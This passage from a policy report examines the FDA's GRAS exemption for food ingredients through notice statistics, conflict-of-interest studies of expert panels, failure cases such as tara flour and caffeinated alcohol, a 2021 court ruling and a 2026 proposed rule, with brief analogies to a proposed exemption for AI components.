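The FDA's replies to notices are the best available evidence of how companies' conclusions fare under outside review. Of the 1,309 notices filed by March 2025, the agency had finished with 1,215. It had no questions about 961 and found an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion in 23. It stopped evaluating the remaining 231, or 19 percent, at the company's request. The proportion stopped at a company's request was 18 percent for human food and 39 percent for animal feed, although the feed figure is based on only 71 completed notices.

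Comparing the FDA's latest totals for human food with GAO's older count shows how companies' use of withdrawal has changed over time. For completed notices, the last column below is the FDA's total minus GAO's. The 90 pending notices are all those still open in March 2025.

| FDA's response | Notices from 1998–2008, as of October 2009 | All other responses, to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 211 | 713 |
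| Evaluation stopped at company's request | 41 | 162 |
| Insufficient basis | 16 | 1 |
| Pending | 6 | 90 |

The FDA found an insufficient basis for 6 percent of the notices it completed in the early period, but for only about 0.1 percent since then. Withdrawals rose from 15 percent to 18 percent, and the combined share of refusals and withdrawals barely changed, from 21 percent to 19 percent. Companies seem to have learned to withdraw before the FDA can refuse, sometimes at the agency's prompting. Officials told GAO that if a company did not answer a request for more information, the FDA might eventually ask it to consider withdrawing.

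A company may withdraw a notice because of a safety concern, a poorly written dossier or a change of business plan. The totals do not separate these reasons, so they are not a count of concealed refusals. By October 2009, companies had made 41 withdrawals and refiled 16 of the withdrawn notices. Some had presumably paused the review while they gathered missing data.

The totals also miss some of the cases in which the FDA had doubts. The agency encourages companies to meet its staff before they file a notice, and GAO reported that a company may decide not to file if the staff expect its evidence to fall short. Such companies don't appear in the statistics, but they may still conclude privately that their ingredients are GRAS, as may companies that withdraw a notice.

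So roughly one notice in five did not end with the FDA satisfied. At the same rate, between 210 and 630 of the 1,000 to 3,000 unreported substances would fail to satisfy the agency, but nobody knows whether that rate applies. Companies may submit their strongest cases and withhold the doubtful ones, which would make the true number higher. Or they may notify mainly when an ingredient is new and their customers want to see a no-questions letter. The unreported conclusions would then more often be simple ones, such as a familiar thickener in another kind of sauce, and the number would be lower.

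### Who decides that experts agree

The legal test refers to the opinion of qualified experts in general, but in practice a few people decide what that opinion is. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) studied 451 GRAS notices that companies submitted between 1997 and 2012. One author classified each notice by who had made the safety decision, and an outside contractor checked a random 15 percent.

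An employee of the manufacturer made the decision in 22.4 percent of the notices, and an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer made it in 13.3 percent. In the remaining 64.3 percent, a panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultant made the decision. The researchers applied criteria from the Institute of Medicine, which defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on professional judgment. By that definition, every decision involved a conflict, because someone with a financial interest in the outcome had employed or chosen the people deciding.

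The researchers found no notice in which a third party had appointed a standing panel, the arrangement they considered least open to influence. This is partly because their sample excluded the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association (FEMA), a trade group that has such a panel but does not use the FDA's notice procedure. As GAO described it, the panel has eight academic members who must disclose their financial interests and do not know which company has submitted a flavor. FEMA reports the panel's conclusions to the FDA, and its member companies are supposed to wait for them before selling a flavor. Neltner and colleagues were less satisfied with the panel's openness because FEMA publishes its decisions without the safety data behind them. Even so, the panel shows that an industry can certify its own products without letting each company choose its own reviewers.

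Membership of the other panels was highly concentrated. Only 216 people filled the 1,004 seats on these 290 panels. Ten of them held 43 percent of the seats, and one served on 128 panels. In total, 225 panels, or 78 percent, included at least one of the ten. This last figure, which has attracted the most attention, adds little information beyond the ten's share of seats. If their seats had been distributed at random, about 86 percent of panels of average size would have included at least one of them. The actual share is lower because the ten often served together.

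Hanlon, Frestedt and Magurany reviewed the first 600 notices in 2017 and also found that companies frequently hired a small group of professionals, according to Matouskova and colleagues. Matouskova's team examined notices from 2015 through 2020 and found that seven people held 46 percent of the 732 panel seats, while more than a hundred others shared the rest. Two of the seven sat together on 28 panels. Some consulting firms repeatedly convened the same members, and in at least two firms a person who organized panels also served on them.

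Fewer companies used panels in the later study. The manufacturer's own employees made the safety decision in 30 percent of notices, up from 22 percent in the earlier study. The law allows this, and the company saves the panel's fee, but the notice then contains no safety opinion from anyone except the company's employees and the people it hired to prepare its case.

Neltner and Maricel Maffini co-wrote both conflict studies and the 2011 estimate, and NRDC's list also came from people who worked on that estimate. This overlap does not make the counts wrong, and anyone can check them because the notices are public. Hanlon and colleagues largely repeated the work. But a few critics gathered much of the evidence against the small group of experts, and it would be more convincing if more people without a position on the exemption had gathered it.

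### The FDA's advice on panels

The FDA has tried to reduce these conflicts through guidance, published in draft in 2017 and in final form in December 2022. It advises companies to assemble a new panel for each case, because members of a standing panel may develop a shared outlook over time. It recommends a balance of expertise and advises against including the manufacturer's former employees, people whose own research is part of the evidence, or anyone who organized the panel. It also recommends that whoever convenes panels adopt a written policy and record how they chose the members, checked them for conflicts and conducted the deliberations.

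Matouskova and colleagues compared panels from the three years before the draft guidance appeared with those from the three years after. They found no sign of improvement and concluded that none of the later panels had followed the recommendations. The result is damaging, but the test was a hard one because the guidance was still a draft throughout the period and has never been binding. The researchers also worked from the notices, where companies do not have to describe how they vetted their panels, so they could have missed a policy kept only in a company's files. However, they could see who sat on the panels, and the same people continued to appear.

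GAO had suggested that notices include information about panelists' independence, but the FDA decided not to require it. A company can therefore disregard the FDA's advice on panels without telling the agency, and the advice doesn't apply if the company relies on an employee instead. Matouskova and colleagues argue that the FDA should apply its standards to everyone who makes a GRAS decision.

As a remedy, Neltner and colleagues preferred a standing panel appointed by a third party, while the FDA recommends temporary panels. Both are reasonable, and they address different problems. Temporary panels bring in new people, whereas a permanent panel can become set in its views. But if companies select a temporary panel, members who want more work have a reason to be agreeable. Members of a permanent panel do not need to please a particular company to be chosen again. The maker of an AI component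 would also choose its experts, so who appoints the panel probably matters more than how long it lasts.

### Whether qualified experts are scarce

Industry's main reply is that few people are qualified to do this work. Two food scientists told GAO that the community of suitable experts is small and that its members will inevitably have corporate ties. An industry consultant added that panelists come from narrow fields and may have produced some of the data they assess. Experience also helps, because someone who has sat on fifty panels knows what the regulations require and what the FDA is likely to ask.

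Neltner and colleagues doubted that the pool of experts was so limited. They noted that many universities train toxicologists and food scientists, and that the Institute of Food Technologists had certified 1,200 people. The certificate does not prove that someone can evaluate a feeding study in rats, so that number is a generous estimate of the pool. Their better evidence is that companies found 216 people they considered qualified to serve at least once. Nothing in the study suggests that the other 206 lacked the skills of the ten who served most. If experts are scarce, the shortage excuses the panels but also weakens the case for the exemption. General recognition requires agreement across a scientific community, which is hard to establish if almost everyone who could give an opinion already works for the industry.

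Supporters of the exemption also point out that it does not lower the legal standard of safety. Even Neltner told FoodNavigator that the standard for GRAS substances is at least as high as the one for petitions. But companies may apply that standard less strictly to their own products than an FDA reviewer would.

The Institute of Food Technologists (IFT) offered a more modest defense in a column about the GAO audit. It acknowledged well-known weaknesses in some GRAS conclusions but said they were by no means present in all. That is probably true, but it is difficult for a consumer, or a food manufacturer buying an ingredient, to tell which conclusions are weak.

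### How often companies are wrong

Neither conflict study examined whether the safety conclusions were correct. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision was mistaken. Neltner and colleagues make the same point. The people they studied may have ignored their employers' interests, or worked for firms with a strong reason to protect their reputations.

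Researchers could use the public notices to test, at least partly, whether frequent panelists were careless or simply experienced. They could compare the FDA's replies to notices from frequent panelists, occasional panelists and company employees. If the ingredients were equally difficult to assess, frequent panelists' notices should end in withdrawal more often if those panelists were careless and less often if they were simply experienced. Neither team reported this comparison.

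The notices cannot show how often panels reject an ingredient or how well they keep unsafe ones off the market. Nestle's *Conflicts of Interest in the Regulation of Food Safety*, a 2013 commentary on the study, observed that if a panel decided that a use was not GRAS, the FDA would never hear of it. All 290 panels in the study reached the conclusion the company wanted, but a different conclusion would not have led to a notice.

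There is better evidence that companies leave out part of the required analysis. EWG's 2022 report cites a 2020 review of almost 900 notices, only one of which had assessed the chemical's effect in combination with similar chemicals in the diet. The law requires this assessment in any judgment of safety. The omission is a failure by nearly every company that submitted its work for inspection, and by the FDA, which has told most companies that it has no questions. It does not prove that people have been eating too much of any of these chemicals.

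The closest thing to an error rate comes from the review of GRAS substances that President Nixon ordered. The FDA hired an independent scientific organization, whose committee of scientists reviewed 422 substances between about 1972 and 1982 and questioned the safety of 35, or 8 percent. For 30 of these, the committee expected the FDA to withdraw GRAS status unless someone supplied evidence of safety. For the other five, including salt, it could not conclude from the evidence that current levels of consumption were harmless.

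The 8 percent counts substances the committee had doubts about, which were not necessarily harmful. The committee had doubts about carnauba wax, for example, because it could find no scientific literature on it, and the FDA later affirmed the wax as GRAS. The figure also doesn't measure self-affirmation, since the review covered substances that the FDA itself regarded as GRAS. Many of these were long familiar, and the proportion might be higher for new chemicals that only their makers have assessed. By the end of 2009, the FDA had affirmed 17 of the 35 substances and had taken no final action on the other 18, and officials could not readily explain why.

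The FDA did little better with outside requests to reconsider a substance. By December 2009, it had decided one of the 11 citizen petitions that GAO followed, and it usually attributed the delay to limited resources and other priorities. By the time of the audit, the FDA had never retracted a no-questions letter. Defenders can cite this as a sign that its reviewers had made few mistakes, but the FDA may also have missed mistakes because it seldom reopened cases.

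Nobody has measured how much illness the exemption causes or prevents. When the FDA analyzed its 2026 proposal, it estimated the costs in detail but said it lacked the data to quantify the benefits. It asked the public for information about deaths and illness from substances that companies had wrongly declared GRAS. Some harm would be very hard to detect even with better records. If an ingredient slightly raised the risk of heart disease over thirty years, no doctor could identify the patients who would have stayed well without it.

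The quality of companies' decisions would be much easier to measure. Suppose the FDA drew 100 self-affirmed uses at random, asked for the files, and had independent scientists apply the legal test. If 10 failed, the failure rate among all self-affirmed uses would probably be between about 5 and 18 percent. The random audits that the FDA promised in 1997 could have produced such a figure at modest cost, but only for companies that had sent notices. To sample the others, the agency would first need a list of their decisions. An AI regulator would lack the same list under the component exemption because makers would not have to report their decisions.

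## Cases where the food exemption failed

Nobody has sampled companies' private safety conclusions, so the known mistakes came to light in other ways, often after people had eaten the product. Sometimes the FDA did not know that an ingredient was on sale. Sometimes a company's experts concluded that experts agreed an ingredient was safe when other experts saw an open dispute. And sometimes nearly everyone, including the FDA, believed that a substance was safe until new evidence appeared. These failures need different remedies. Requiring companies to notify the FDA would reduce secrecy but would not correct a mistaken belief that the FDA shared.

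### Tara flour

In spring 2022, the American frozen-food delivery company Daily Harvest began selling a plant-based product called French Lentil + Leek Crumbles. One ingredient was tara flour, a protein source made from the germ of a South American tree's seeds. Food companies already used tara gum, a thickener from another part of the same seed, and its safety was well established. The flour is a different substance and had no known history of use in American food.

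Daily Harvest distributed about 28,000 units from April 28 to June 17, according to the FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022). Customers complained of severe abdominal pain, jaundice and dark urine, and the company began a recall on June 17, though a later FDA memo dates it to June 23. By October, the FDA had received 393 reports of illness, or about one for every 71 units, with 133 hospitalizations and no deaths. Marler (2023), a lawyer who represented 339 of the people affected, wrote in *Letter to Deputy Commissioner Jones* that about 470 people were affected and more than 40 had lost their gallbladders.

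The FDA apparently knew nothing about the flour beforehand. Marler's firm searched the agency's records and found no sign that the Peruvian producer had sought GRAS status or approval. The flour had passed from that producer to an importer in Colorado, a manufacturer in Minnesota and finally Daily Harvest. Any of the four could have concluded that it was GRAS without having to tell the FDA. The only known toxicity test was an unpublished six-week rat study from 2021. In *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour* (2024), FDA toxicologists judged the study's doses and duration insufficient.

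Perhaps nobody in the supply chain made a self-affirmation in this case, even a mistaken one. Such an omission is hard to notice because the exemption doesn't require companies to report their conclusions, so the FDA can't distinguish an ingredient that a company has privately assessed from one that nobody has.

The crumbles clearly made people ill, but it is less certain that the tara flour in them was the cause. Food Safety News' *FDA says tara flour was likely behind illnesses* (2023) reported that the FDA collected 32 samples of the crumbles and found nothing in them that explained the illnesses, though the article's headline went further than the agency had. Stronger evidence came from another company, Revive Superfoods, whose smoothie caused similar symptoms. According to Marler, tara flour from the same producer was the only ingredient the two products shared. Two Canadian patients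 also had liver injuries after drinking a smoothie that contained tara flour, and again when they had more of it.

Researchers have proposed that baikiain, an amino acid in the flour, caused the injuries. Mice given a large dose of it showed signs of liver stress within hours. Other researchers found the metal gadolinium in a separately purchased sample of the flour and suggested accidental contamination instead. In May 2024, the FDA said it had "found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak". In its *Signal Report Tara Flour* (2025), the Swiss food safety office (BLV) concluded from the published studies that tara protein was very probably the cause. The shared ingredient and the repeated injuries make the Swiss view more convincing, although they don't rule out a contaminant in the flour.

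The FDA could decide the flour's legal status without settling this question, since the burden of proof lay with whoever used it. Twenty-three months after the recall, the agency announced that tara flour was not GRAS because it had found no history of use before 1958 and no adequate safety study. Canada's food inspection agency had advised businesses to stop buying and selling the flour eight months before the FDA's announcement.

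Premarket review would almost certainly have kept the flour off the market in 2022, because there was so little evidence to submit. A proper study might not have revealed the danger, since some people may be genetically more sensitive to the flour than others. A duty to notify might also have worked, but only if one of the four companies had obeyed it and an FDA scientist had read the notice before sales began.

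### Caffeine in alcoholic drinks

In 2010, the FDA warned four companies about adding caffeine to alcohol. One was Phusion Projects of Chicago, which made Four Loko, a fruit-flavored malt drink. Some drinks of this type contained as much alcohol as five or six beers and as much caffeine as two cups of coffee, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *Attorney General McKenna applauds FDA's action*.

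The main danger of mixing caffeine with alcohol is that it makes people feel less drunk without making them less impaired, so they may keep drinking or decide to drive. In an experiment published in 2006, people who had an energy drink with their alcohol felt less intoxicated, but their coordination and reaction times were no better.

State officials noticed the problem before the FDA acted. In 2007, thirty state attorneys general complained to the federal alcohol bureau about the advertising of caffeinated alcoholic drinks. The next year, under pressure from attorneys general, MillerCoors agreed to remove the stimulants from Sparks, then the market leader (Hughlett, 2009, *Caffeinated alcoholic drinks stir up legal concerns*). Four Loko was on sale by the time that article appeared in August 2009. In September, a group of attorneys general asked the FDA to find that the caffeine was not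 GRAS, and enclosed a report by outside medical experts.

In November 2009, the FDA gave manufacturers 30 days to supply their evidence. Phusion replied on time, but only to say that it would send a GRAS notice later, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2010). It filed the notice more than seven months after the request, and the drink stayed on sale in the meantime. A company should have its evidence before it concludes that an ingredient is GRAS, so the delay suggests that Phusion did not have a complete file when it began selling.

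Phusion Projects (2010) said that an independent panel of scientific experts had found that adding caffeine to alcohol was safe. But in its notice, the company relied mainly on studies of caffeine without alcohol and criticized the design of studies that had found harm from the combination. The FDA replied that flaws in those studies would not prove the drink safe, and that the literature as a whole had given qualified experts reason for concern. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it tested a calendar plugin on its own and concluded that the plugin was safe to connect to an assistant that reads strangers' messages.

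The evidence of harm had weaknesses. The FDA's *Review of the safety of caffeine added to alcoholic beverages* (2010) acknowledged that most of the human data came from interviews, questionnaires and surveys of college students, and that basing a food safety judgment on complex human behavior was novel. *FDA's Caffeine Power Grab*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, argued that a century of mixing caffeine with alcohol had shown the combination to be safe. That experience is relevant, but a rum and cola is very different from a single can containing as much alcohol as five beers. Phusion also had to show that experts agreed its product was safe, and by 2010 they clearly did not agree.

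Phusion is the best example of biased judgment, because it paid for a safety case that mostly avoided the combination it was selling. Nothing here proves that its panel was dishonest. Requiring earlier notice would have exposed the weak argument sooner. To get a better argument, the FDA would have needed someone other than the company to choose the experts.

An FDA review before sale would probably have stopped Four Loko, since the 2006 research had already been published. The federal alcohol bureau did approve the drink's label in advance, after Phusion disclosed that it would contain caffeine, but that approval did not cover whether the caffeine was GRAS. Premarket review is therefore useful only if the reviewer is responsible for the right question.

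The drink disappeared quickly once the FDA acted. On November 16, 2010, the day before the agency published its warning letters, Phusion announced that it would remove the caffeine. It told the FDA it expected the old version to be off store shelves by December 13. At least fifteen months had passed since Four Loko went on sale, and more than three years since the attorneys general first complained about such drinks.

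### Theobromine and the withdrawn notice

The FDA sometimes finds that an ingredient's safety case is weak before anyone reports an illness, and the ingredient can still reach the market. For example, a company called Theocorp sent the FDA a GRAS notice for adding theobromine, a mild stimulant that occurs naturally in chocolate, to foods such as bread, cereal and drinks. The Natural Resources Defense Council described the exchange in its 2014 report on unreported ingredients, using correspondence it obtained through a freedom of information request.

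Theocorp estimated that people would consume more than five times the amount of theobromine that its consultant considered safe. It also could not convincingly explain the damage to the testes of rats and rabbits in earlier studies. The company withdrew its notice, as companies do with about one in five notices. The Council later found theobromine in the ingredient lists of more than 20 products. The labels do not name the supplier, so it is unclear whether Theocorp kept selling theobromine, but withdrawing the notice left it free to do so.

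The Council did not link these products to any illness, so there is no delay between sale and harm to measure. The FDA's reviewers found the problem by reading the file, which is what premarket review is for. If the company had needed approval, the FDA could have withheld it until the company answered the questions. Instead, a competent reviewer examined the company's biased judgment, but the company could end the review by asking. The obvious remedy is to bar sales after a withdrawal until the company resolves the reviewer's concerns. Publishing those concerns would be a weaker remedy, but it would at least warn food manufacturers considering the ingredient.

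### Cyclamate

Abbott Laboratories began selling the sweetener cyclamate around 1950, and the FDA included it in its first list of GRAS substances after the 1958 amendment. By the 1960s it was common in diet drinks. In 1969, a study sponsored by Abbott found bladder tumors in 8 of 240 rats fed large amounts of a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. The government removed cyclamate from the GRAS list that October.

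President Nixon ordered the wider review of GRAS substances the same month, only after one sweetener had caused public alarm. The review was the most systematic attempt to find out whether old safety judgments still held.

The FDA itself had listed cyclamate, and the manufacturer's own study produced the evidence against it, so secrecy played no part in the case. A review in 1950 would probably have approved the sweetener, perhaps rightly, because later studies generally failed to confirm the cancer finding. In 1985, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence did not indicate that cyclamate causes cancer by itself, although it might promote the effect of other carcinogens. The European Union permits cyclamate today, but the United States has never reapproved it.

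Cyclamate is usually cited to show that experts may agree too soon that a substance is safe, but they may also abandon a sound judgment too quickly. Regular re-examination corrects both errors if the regulator can restore a substance as well as remove it.

### Partly hydrogenated oils

Partially hydrogenated oil was the deadliest of these cases and the least secret. Manufacturers add hydrogen to vegetable oil to make it firmer and slower to spoil. If they stop the process partway, the oil contains trans fat, usually 25 to 45 percent of the total. Margarine, shortening and baked goods have contained such oils since the 1940s. Companies considered the common ones GRAS because people had eaten them before 1958, according to the FDA's *Tentative Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2013).

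The FDA shared the industry's view. It affirmed partly hydrogenated rapeseed oil as GRAS in 1985 after considering scientific evidence. In 1989, it affirmed partly hydrogenated oil from menhaden, a fish, because it was comparable to the hydrogenated vegetable oils already in common use. The FDA's regulations did not list the most widely used of those vegetable oils as GRAS, and companies sold them based on their own conclusions that the oils were GRAS.

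Scientists found the harm from trans fat through controlled feeding trials and long studies of large populations. By 1999, the FDA considered the evidence that trans fat raises harmful cholesterol strong enough to propose listing the amount on food labels. The oils containing it had by then been in wide use for more than fifty years. A review before sale in the 1940s would almost certainly have missed the problem, and the FDA did miss it when it reviewed the oils in the 1980s.

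Expert consensus on partially hydrogenated oils changed faster than the law. In 2004, the CSPI petitioned the FDA to act against the oils, estimating that replacing them could save more than 22,000 lives a year. The FDA tentatively decided in 2013 that they were no longer GRAS, citing a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that removing those still in use could prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths from heart disease annually. Some commenters argued that the FDA had to prove a "severe conflict" among experts. In its *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2015), the FDA answered that the absence of a consensus was enough.

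Companies then had until June 2018 to comply, and Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Issues Final Rule to Complete 2015 Decision* gives January 1, 2021 as the final compliance date. If use of the oils had stayed constant, they would have caused 9,000 to 21,000 deaths in the first three years of that grace period. The true number was probably lower because companies were already changing their recipes.

Much of the improvement had come earlier, from disclosure under the labeling rule that took effect in 2006. The FDA estimated that adults ate an average of 4.6 grams of trans fat a day from these oils in 2003, and that everyone aged two and over ate an average of 1.3 grams a day in 2010. But a company could declare zero trans fat if a serving contained less than half a gram. Four servings with 0.4 grams each would supply 1.6 grams, more than the 2010 daily average, from food labeled as having none.

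A company that relied on the consensus in 1960 made an honest judgment by the standards of the time. A substance loses GRAS status when experts no longer agree that it is safe, but a company may have little reason to re-examine a conclusion its products depend on. An expiry date would force it to do so. AI components change much faster than food, so conclusions about them would have to expire much sooner.

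### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases are a poor guide to how often the exemption fails, because they came to light only when something went wrong. The list of recent memos in the FDA's *Post-market Determinations that the Use of a Substance is Not GRAS* has 16 entries, including tara flour and caffeinated alcohol. The FDA warns that this inventory is incomplete. The inventory includes substances that few people would expect experts to consider safe in food, such as tianeptine, an antidepressant in some countries. Dividing 16 by an estimated 1,000 to 3,000 unreported substances would not give a meaningful failure rate.

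Defenders of the exemption can point out that most exempted ingredients have no known harm, and that outbreaks like the one in 2022 are rare. This is good evidence that companies seldom sell ingredients that quickly make many customers ill, since doing so risks lawsuits and costly recalls. It is much weaker evidence about slow harm. Heart disease was killing about 600,000 Americans a year when the FDA made its tentative decision on hydrogenated oils, so even 7,000 deaths were little more than 1 percent of the total. Without feeding trials and population studies, nobody would have noticed them.

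A fair test of the exemption would also count harmful substances that the FDA had formally approved. If approved additives proved harmful as often as exempted ones, review would add little. The cases above suggest only that review would have helped with tara flour, caffeinated alcohol and theobromine, and probably not with cyclamate or hydrogenated oils.

### Would anyone notice a harmful AI component?

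Tara flour was identified quickly because the illness was severe, began within days and had unusual symptoms, and because customers knew what they had eaten. *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations* reports that the FDA had evaluated just 33 reports by June 23, 2022, and that every complaint named the crumbles. Investigators could then use the ingredient list to compare the crumbles with the smoothie, and Daily Harvest could email the people who had bought its product.

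Of the three AI examples, the tool that runs code is the most likely to cause harm that a user would notice. The user will probably find out soon if it deletes a folder, but may never know if it copies the folder to another machine. Similarly, someone whose appointments the calendar plugin has forwarded to a stranger has no symptom like jaundice, and may have no reason to complain.

The shoe shop's customers would notice a wrong answer about a return. They would be much less likely to discover that fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because hardly any of them would ask it for help with a weapon. Anyone who did and got an answer would be unlikely to report it. Someone would have to test for this failure deliberately, which makes it more like the harm from trans fat than the harm from tara flour.

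Even a visible harm may be hard to trace. An agent might use ten tools from different makers in one task, and its user may not know their names or versions. Some software companies publish a "bill of materials" listing a product's components, which is the nearest counterpart to an ingredient list. To help with an AI incident, such a list would need to include the base model, the fine-tuned version, every connected tool and each tool's permissions, such as whether the calendar plugin could send invitations.

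AI developers have one advantage over the food investigators, who found nothing useful in 32 samples of the crumbles. A developer who keeps detailed logs can see which tool ran and on what instruction, and can often run the same version again. But the logs may contain private messages, and the maker of a plugin may not have access to the assistant's logs.

Recall could also work better for AI components than it does for food. A company that hosts a model or tool can switch it off for everyone within minutes, whereas Daily Harvest had to ask customers to search their freezers. The shoe shop's supplier could switch off the fine-tuned model if it hosted the model itself. If the code-running tool is a program that people download, its maker can publish a corrected version, but it may have no list of users to warn and no way to remove the copies they already have.

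## Court rulings and reform proposals for the food exemption

Critics have tried for years to make companies tell the FDA when they declare an ingredient GRAS. In 2021 a federal court refused to order this. In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring notice, though companies could still sell first. Lawyers disagree about whether the agency has the power to require even that.

### The 2021 ruling

In May 2017, five advocacy groups sued to overturn the 2016 rule, which let companies decide whether to notify the FDA. According to CSPI's *Secret GRAS rule*, the court dismissed three of the groups the next year, including CSPI, because they had not shown that the rule injured them. The Center for Food Safety and EDF continued the case, but the judge rejected all their arguments in *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al* (Broderick, 2021).

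The groups' broadest argument was that the FDA had unlawfully delegated the duty Congress gave it to keep food safe by letting manufacturers judge their own ingredients in secret. An agency may not hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress allows it. Broderick answered that the FDA had delegated nothing, because the statute had never required it to approve GRAS uses in advance. Manufacturers would have had the same freedom without the FDA's rule, and the agency could still act against a company whose conclusion it thought wrong. He relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court had let the federal wildlife service authorize states and tribes to kill cormorants without getting a permit each time.

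The groups also argued that the statute implied a duty to notify the FDA. When the FDA evaluates an additive, it must consider the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, which it can't do properly without knowing what companies have already put in food. Broderick accepted that secrecy might hinder the FDA but doubted that Congress would have created a duty to notify so indirectly. He concluded that the statute did not address the question.

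That silence decided the case because of the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision. If a statute was silent or ambiguous, a court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judge would have preferred another. Broderick found the FDA's choice reasonable. The agency regulated about 78 percent of the US food supply but spent only 19 percent of its budget on food, and Congress had amended the food law several times without requiring notice. Companies had also become more forthcoming, filing about 34 notices a year under the simpler procedure, up from about 8 petitions a year from 1987 to 1996, when the FDA still offered to affirm GRAS status itself.

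The increase is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows that companies preferred notices to petitions, but not how many conclusions they never disclosed. Under *Chevron*, though, the FDA's policy only had to be defensible, not the best one.

Broderick treated the complaint about biased experts similarly. He considered the study by Neltner and colleagues, which found a conflict of interest in every decision it examined, and acknowledged that the concern might be valid. But the statute does not mention conflicts of interest, and the FDA had by then issued draft guidance on them. He noted that it was unclear whether the FDA had the authority to make notice mandatory, and he declined to rewrite the law, saying that the remedy the plaintiffs sought "lies with Congress, not me."

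The ruling therefore established that the FDA did not have to require notice. It left open whether the FDA could.

### What the FDA proposed in 2026

In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore ending self-affirmation. The milder rule that the agency proposed on August 11, 2026, would require a company that sells a substance based on its own GRAS conclusion to send the FDA a notice explaining the basis for that conclusion, unless an exception applied. The criteria for GRAS status would stay the same. The public can comment until December 9.

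The FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether a submission was complete enough to file. Filing alone would satisfy the company's duty, even if the agency later found the evidence inadequate. The FDA would then have 180 days to evaluate the notice and could extend this twice by 90 days, so the process could take up to 405 days. Food Safety Magazine reports an FDA estimate that a full notice takes 180 hours to prepare, or about four and a half working weeks for one person.

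Under the proposal, the company could start selling before it sent the notice and continue during the review. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* quotes the proposal's statement that the rule "does not establish a premarket review program for purportedly GRAS substances". The table compares the proposal with the present system and with the approval that food additives need.

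| Route | Must the company tell the FDA? | Safety evidence it must send | May it sell before the FDA answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAS use, current rule | No | None, unless it chooses to file a notice | Yes |
| New GRAS use, proposed rule | Yes | A full notice | Yes |
| Existing GRAS use, proposed streamlined route | Yes | None at first | Yes |
| Food additive | Yes | A full petition | No |

The tara flour case shows how much timing matters. Daily Harvest distributed its lentil crumbles for 50 days before the recall began. If someone in the supply chain had sent a notice on the first day, the FDA could have spent 45 of those days deciding whether to file it. An alert reviewer might have noticed within a week that the only toxicity study was short and unpublished, but the proposal would not require anyone to look that quickly or require the company to wait.

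Failing to notify the FDA would also carry no separate penalty and would not by itself make the food unlawful. The FDA would only treat the failure as one factor in choosing which substances to review after they are on the market. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Expands Post-Market Review of Food Chemical Safety* (2026) describes a systematic process for such reviews that the agency finalized in May, along with a draft scheme for ranking chemicals. But the agency cannot easily rank an ingredient that a company never reported, because it has to discover the ingredient before it can consider the missing notice.

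Withdrawing a notice would have a consequence for the first time. If the FDA stopped evaluating a notice, at the company's request or for its own reasons, the company would no longer have met its duty to notify. A company that withdrew a notice after the FDA questioned it, as Theocorp did with theobromine, could keep selling the ingredient but might move up the list for review. The agency could also revise or rescind a no-questions letter.

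### The exceptions

The proposal has seven exceptions for human food, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) sets out. A company would not need to send a full notice for a use if:

1. an FDA no-questions letter already covers it, even one sent to another company;
2. FDA regulations list or affirm it as GRAS;
3. it falls under older provisions that treat some uses as GRAS without listing them, such as natural foods that people widely ate for nutrition before 1958 and that have no known harmful effects;
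4. the FDA has considered it through another established process, such as its consultations on genetically engineered plants or cultured animal cells, and has not publicly called for a notice;
5. the FDA has exempted it because people would consume so little;
6. it is a packaging use covered by a separate notification that is already in effect;
7. it was on the market before the rule took effect, and the FDA has put it on a public list through the streamlined route.

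Most of these spare the FDA from examining the same thing twice. The fourth is more controversial. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), of the advocacy group Consumer Reports, object in *A Regulatory Mirage* that the consultations are voluntary and that the FDA does not independently verify safety during them.

None of the seven exceptions is specific to flavors. The flavor industry's standing panel has evaluated 3,016 substances, and the FDA counts 1,740 of them on the market as GRAS with no regulation authorizing or prohibiting their use as flavors. The makers of those 1,740 substances would have to notify the agency or use one of the exceptions.

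The streamlined route would be open for one year after the rule took effect. The company would name the substance, describe its uses and show that it was already on sale, but would not have to submit safety data. If it had earlier withdrawn a notice for the substance, it would have to give the file number, which would let the FDA find the questions it had raised before. The route would be closed to uses that the FDA had already found to lack a sufficient basis for GRAS status or not to be GRAS. Once a use was on the public list, other companies could rely on that listing.

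The practical reason for this route is the number of substances involved. The FDA's central estimate is that 2,000 are in use without notice. Companies have filed about 48 notices a year since 1998, so requiring a full notice for each substance would bring in roughly forty years' worth at once, and preparing them would take about 360,000 hours. A list without evidence would take much less work, and it would at last give the agency something to sample for the random audits it promised in 1997. The FDA could also demand a full notice or a petition for any substance on the list that worried it.

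Ronholm and Hansen fear that companies would rush new ingredients onto the market to avoid sending data. Companies would have less time to do this than the two suggest, because a use would have to be on sale before the rule took effect, 60 days after publication, rather than before the one-year window closed. But the incentive is real and already exists. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider the timing of product launches because eligibility will depend on the date of sale, not on when the company completed its safety analysis.

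### Very low exposure

The fifth exception would widen an exemption called the threshold of regulation, which the FDA created in 1995 for substances that migrate into food in tiny amounts from packaging and equipment. In the rule that established it, FDA (1995), the agency said it had been reluctant to set such a threshold until toxicity data on many representative compounds became available. If hardly any studied chemicals do harm at a very low dose, an unstudied one probably won't either. The exemption excludes known and suspected carcinogens.

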